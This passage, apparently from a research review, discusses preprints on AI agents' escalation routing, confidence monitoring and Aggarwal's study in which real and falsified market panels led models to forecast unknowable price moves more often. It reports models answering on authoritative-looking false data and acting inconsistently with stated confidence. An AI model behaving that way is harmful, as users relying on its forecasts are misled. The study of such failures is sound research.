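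The benefit also depends on how often the people and tools that take over are right. If they solve every escalated part, the share of parts completed correctly rises from 43% to 75%. In a separate check on 540 escalated parts, however, they were right only 50.2% of the time. The preprint estimates that, at that accuracy, routing raises success from 37% to 47%. Escalating everything would raise it to about 50%, so the case for routing depends on the cost of each escalation. In the preprint's cost model, routing adds only 0.28% to the total cost, which gives little reason to limit escalation.

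The preprint also compares routing by domain with three methods that escalate the same share of parts, 48.4%, based on the model's confidence in each part. The failure rate in weak domains was zero with domain routing, 31.7% with a confidence threshold, 32.3% with a measure of self-consistency and 30.2% with recalibrated confidence. This comparison favours domain routing, which escalates parts in weak domains, because it counts only failures in those domains and ignores errors the other methods catch in strong domains. A fairer test would count errors in all domains.

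The same comparison casts doubt on the models' monitoring. The three confidence-based methods cut weak-domain failures by 49% to 52%, while escalating 48.4% of parts at random would have cut them by about 48%. Confidence in individual parts therefore added almost nothing over random escalation, although an outside rule based on stated confidence did raise scores in RiskEval.

The preprint reports a large reduction in failures, but its size is uncertain because the figures range from 53% to 76%. The abstract gives 76%, a table comparing benchmarks gives 62%, and the analysis by task format gives about 60%. A check of different definitions of a weak domain gives 53% for the main definition. Technical errors left 28% of the parts without a usable response, and counting these as wrong gives about 56%. The 76% figure may be higher because the tasks ran in three formats, one of which had no routing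 condition. If the 0.600 baseline includes that format and the 0.143 does not, the two averages cover different tasks.

### Market data that prompts models to answer

Evidence that an agent receives during a task can change its choice without making its answer more reliable. Aggarwal (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a preprint from August, by asking 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether an asset's price would be higher after a set period. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The events came after the models' training data ended, and the search tool could not return information about the future.

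The first experiment used 40 stock-price questions and increasing amounts of real market data. A later experiment used 24 combinations of asset and date, and replaced some or all of the numbers with values from other dates. The altered data was internally consistent, so the models couldn't detect the change.

| Experiment | What the model saw | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | Question alone | 6.5% |
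| Real data | Two prices | 14.8% |
| Real data | Full panel of prices and indicators | 54.0% |
| Real data | Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |
| False data | Short real panel | 24.5% |
| False data | Full real panel | 37.6% |
| False data | Full panel, indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| False data | Full panel, every number replaced | 36.8% |

The largest change, about 48 percentage points, came from real data. The false panels raised the answer rate by 12 to 14 points over the short panel, about as much as the full real panel did. (The preprint sometimes describes the short panel as no panel, but it contains a price, two indicators and a recent price change.)

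Aggarwal concludes that the models respond to the panel's authoritative look and not to its information. The result fits this, but a model that read every number carefully would also respond similarly to real and false panels, because it couldn't tell them apart. Even the real panel didn't help the models predict prices, which is stronger evidence against them. On the 40 questions, their forecasts with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

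Three Claude models account for most of the effect of the false panels. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4% of questions with the short panel, 63% with the full real panel and 71% when the indicators were false. Four models never answered, though one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave unreadable replies. Two OpenAI models and Gemma 4 31B answered nearly everything regardless of the panel. The results also varied between sets of questions. With the full real panel, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 46% of the questions in this experiment but none in a later set about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 13% in this experiment and 86% in the later set.

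When a question could be answered from the data shown, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, the models never declined to answer, and 99.9% of their answers were right. So they were not simply misreading the panels.

Models made better choices when they had to assess the question before acting, as with prompt chaining in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. When prompted to first classify the question as knowable or not, they answered 10% of questions with the full panel, down from 54%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced the rate only to 48%. The models called 90% of the full-panel questions unknowable, and they almost never answered a question after saying so.

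### Why calibration checks missed the change

The answer rate rose by 48 points, but the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Calibration checks assess the probabilities a model gives, so they don't measure how often it answers. For example, if two models always say 50% on coin-flip questions, both are perfectly calibrated, even if one answers 6 of 100 questions and the other answers 54.

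With the full panel, the overall averages were also close, with a mean stated probability of 49.1% and prices rising in 50.6% of cases. But prices rose only 35% of the time when models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, and 67% of the time when they gave 35% to 45%. Calibration error was an inconsistent sign of this reversal, at 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten. The reversal may be specific to the period tested, because the models mostly made the same forecasts about the same 40 cases.

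A test with only answerable questions would also miss the change. The models would score almost perfectly, and answering more often would look like an improvement.

It is less clear that the models' beliefs stayed the same while their actions changed. The prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the average of 4.7 points comes from about 31 answers and the average of 7.7 from 257, with different mixes of models and questions. We don't know what probabilities the models would have given when they declined. Asking for them in a separate conversation, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their four-phase study, would show whether the same model held the same belief and acted differently.

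The answer rate also overstates how boldly the models acted. It counts even a forecast of 52%, which is reasonable to give a client when the outcome is close to a coin flip. Counting only forecasts at least 15 percentage points from 50% lowers the rate with the full panel from 54% to 7.5%. Most of the change was models switching from declining to giving a weak forecast. The prompt set no penalty for answering, so these forecasts don't clearly violate any threshold.

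Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline such questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. On the original 40 questions, it never gave a forecast, and it still answered the ones it could resolve from the data. But when the required reply format didn't allow reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from between 89% and 99% to between 46% and 78% across 11 trained versions, and several versions often ran a useless web search instead of declining. This matters for agents because software often requires their replies in a fixed format.

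### What agent evaluations leave out

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found that most studies of uncertainty in agents score only the final answer. Such a score can't show whether a warning came early enough to prevent a mistake. They found no shared collection of agent runs from several domains that researchers could use to compare confidence measures during a task. They also warn that a measure may seem to predict failure only because it rises with the length of a run, since longer runs fail more often. Researchers can check for this by comparing the measure with a count of the steps so far. On HotpotQA, that count gave better-calibrated forecasts than Qwen2.5-32B's own stated probabilities (an error of 0.046 compared with 0.125), though it was slightly worse at telling successful runs from failures.

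Princeton University publishes reliability scores for agents, in which GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on another. In agent testing, "consistency" usually means that repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. This differs from decision consistency, which is whether an agent's actions fit its confidence. For example, an agent that always pays without checking the date behaves identically on every run, even if it states 40% confidence that the date is right.

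None of these studies followed agents in real use. *MIRROR* includes 320 tasks modelled on workflows such as supply chains and fraud screening, but these tasks are also constructed. The results therefore don't show how often deployed agents act against their own confidence, or how much harm it does when they do.

Ordinary logs from a deployed agent would not be enough to show whether its confidence guides its decisions. Researchers would need the agent's confidence before each important step, the options it had and their drawbacks, what it did and how the task ended. Some outcomes would also be missing. When an agent hands a step to a person, the log records whether the person succeeded but not whether the agent would have. If the agent escalates whenever its confidence is low, its low-confidence judgements never get tested. One remedy is to let the agent go ahead on a random sample of low-risk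 steps that it would normally escalate, and record how often it is right.
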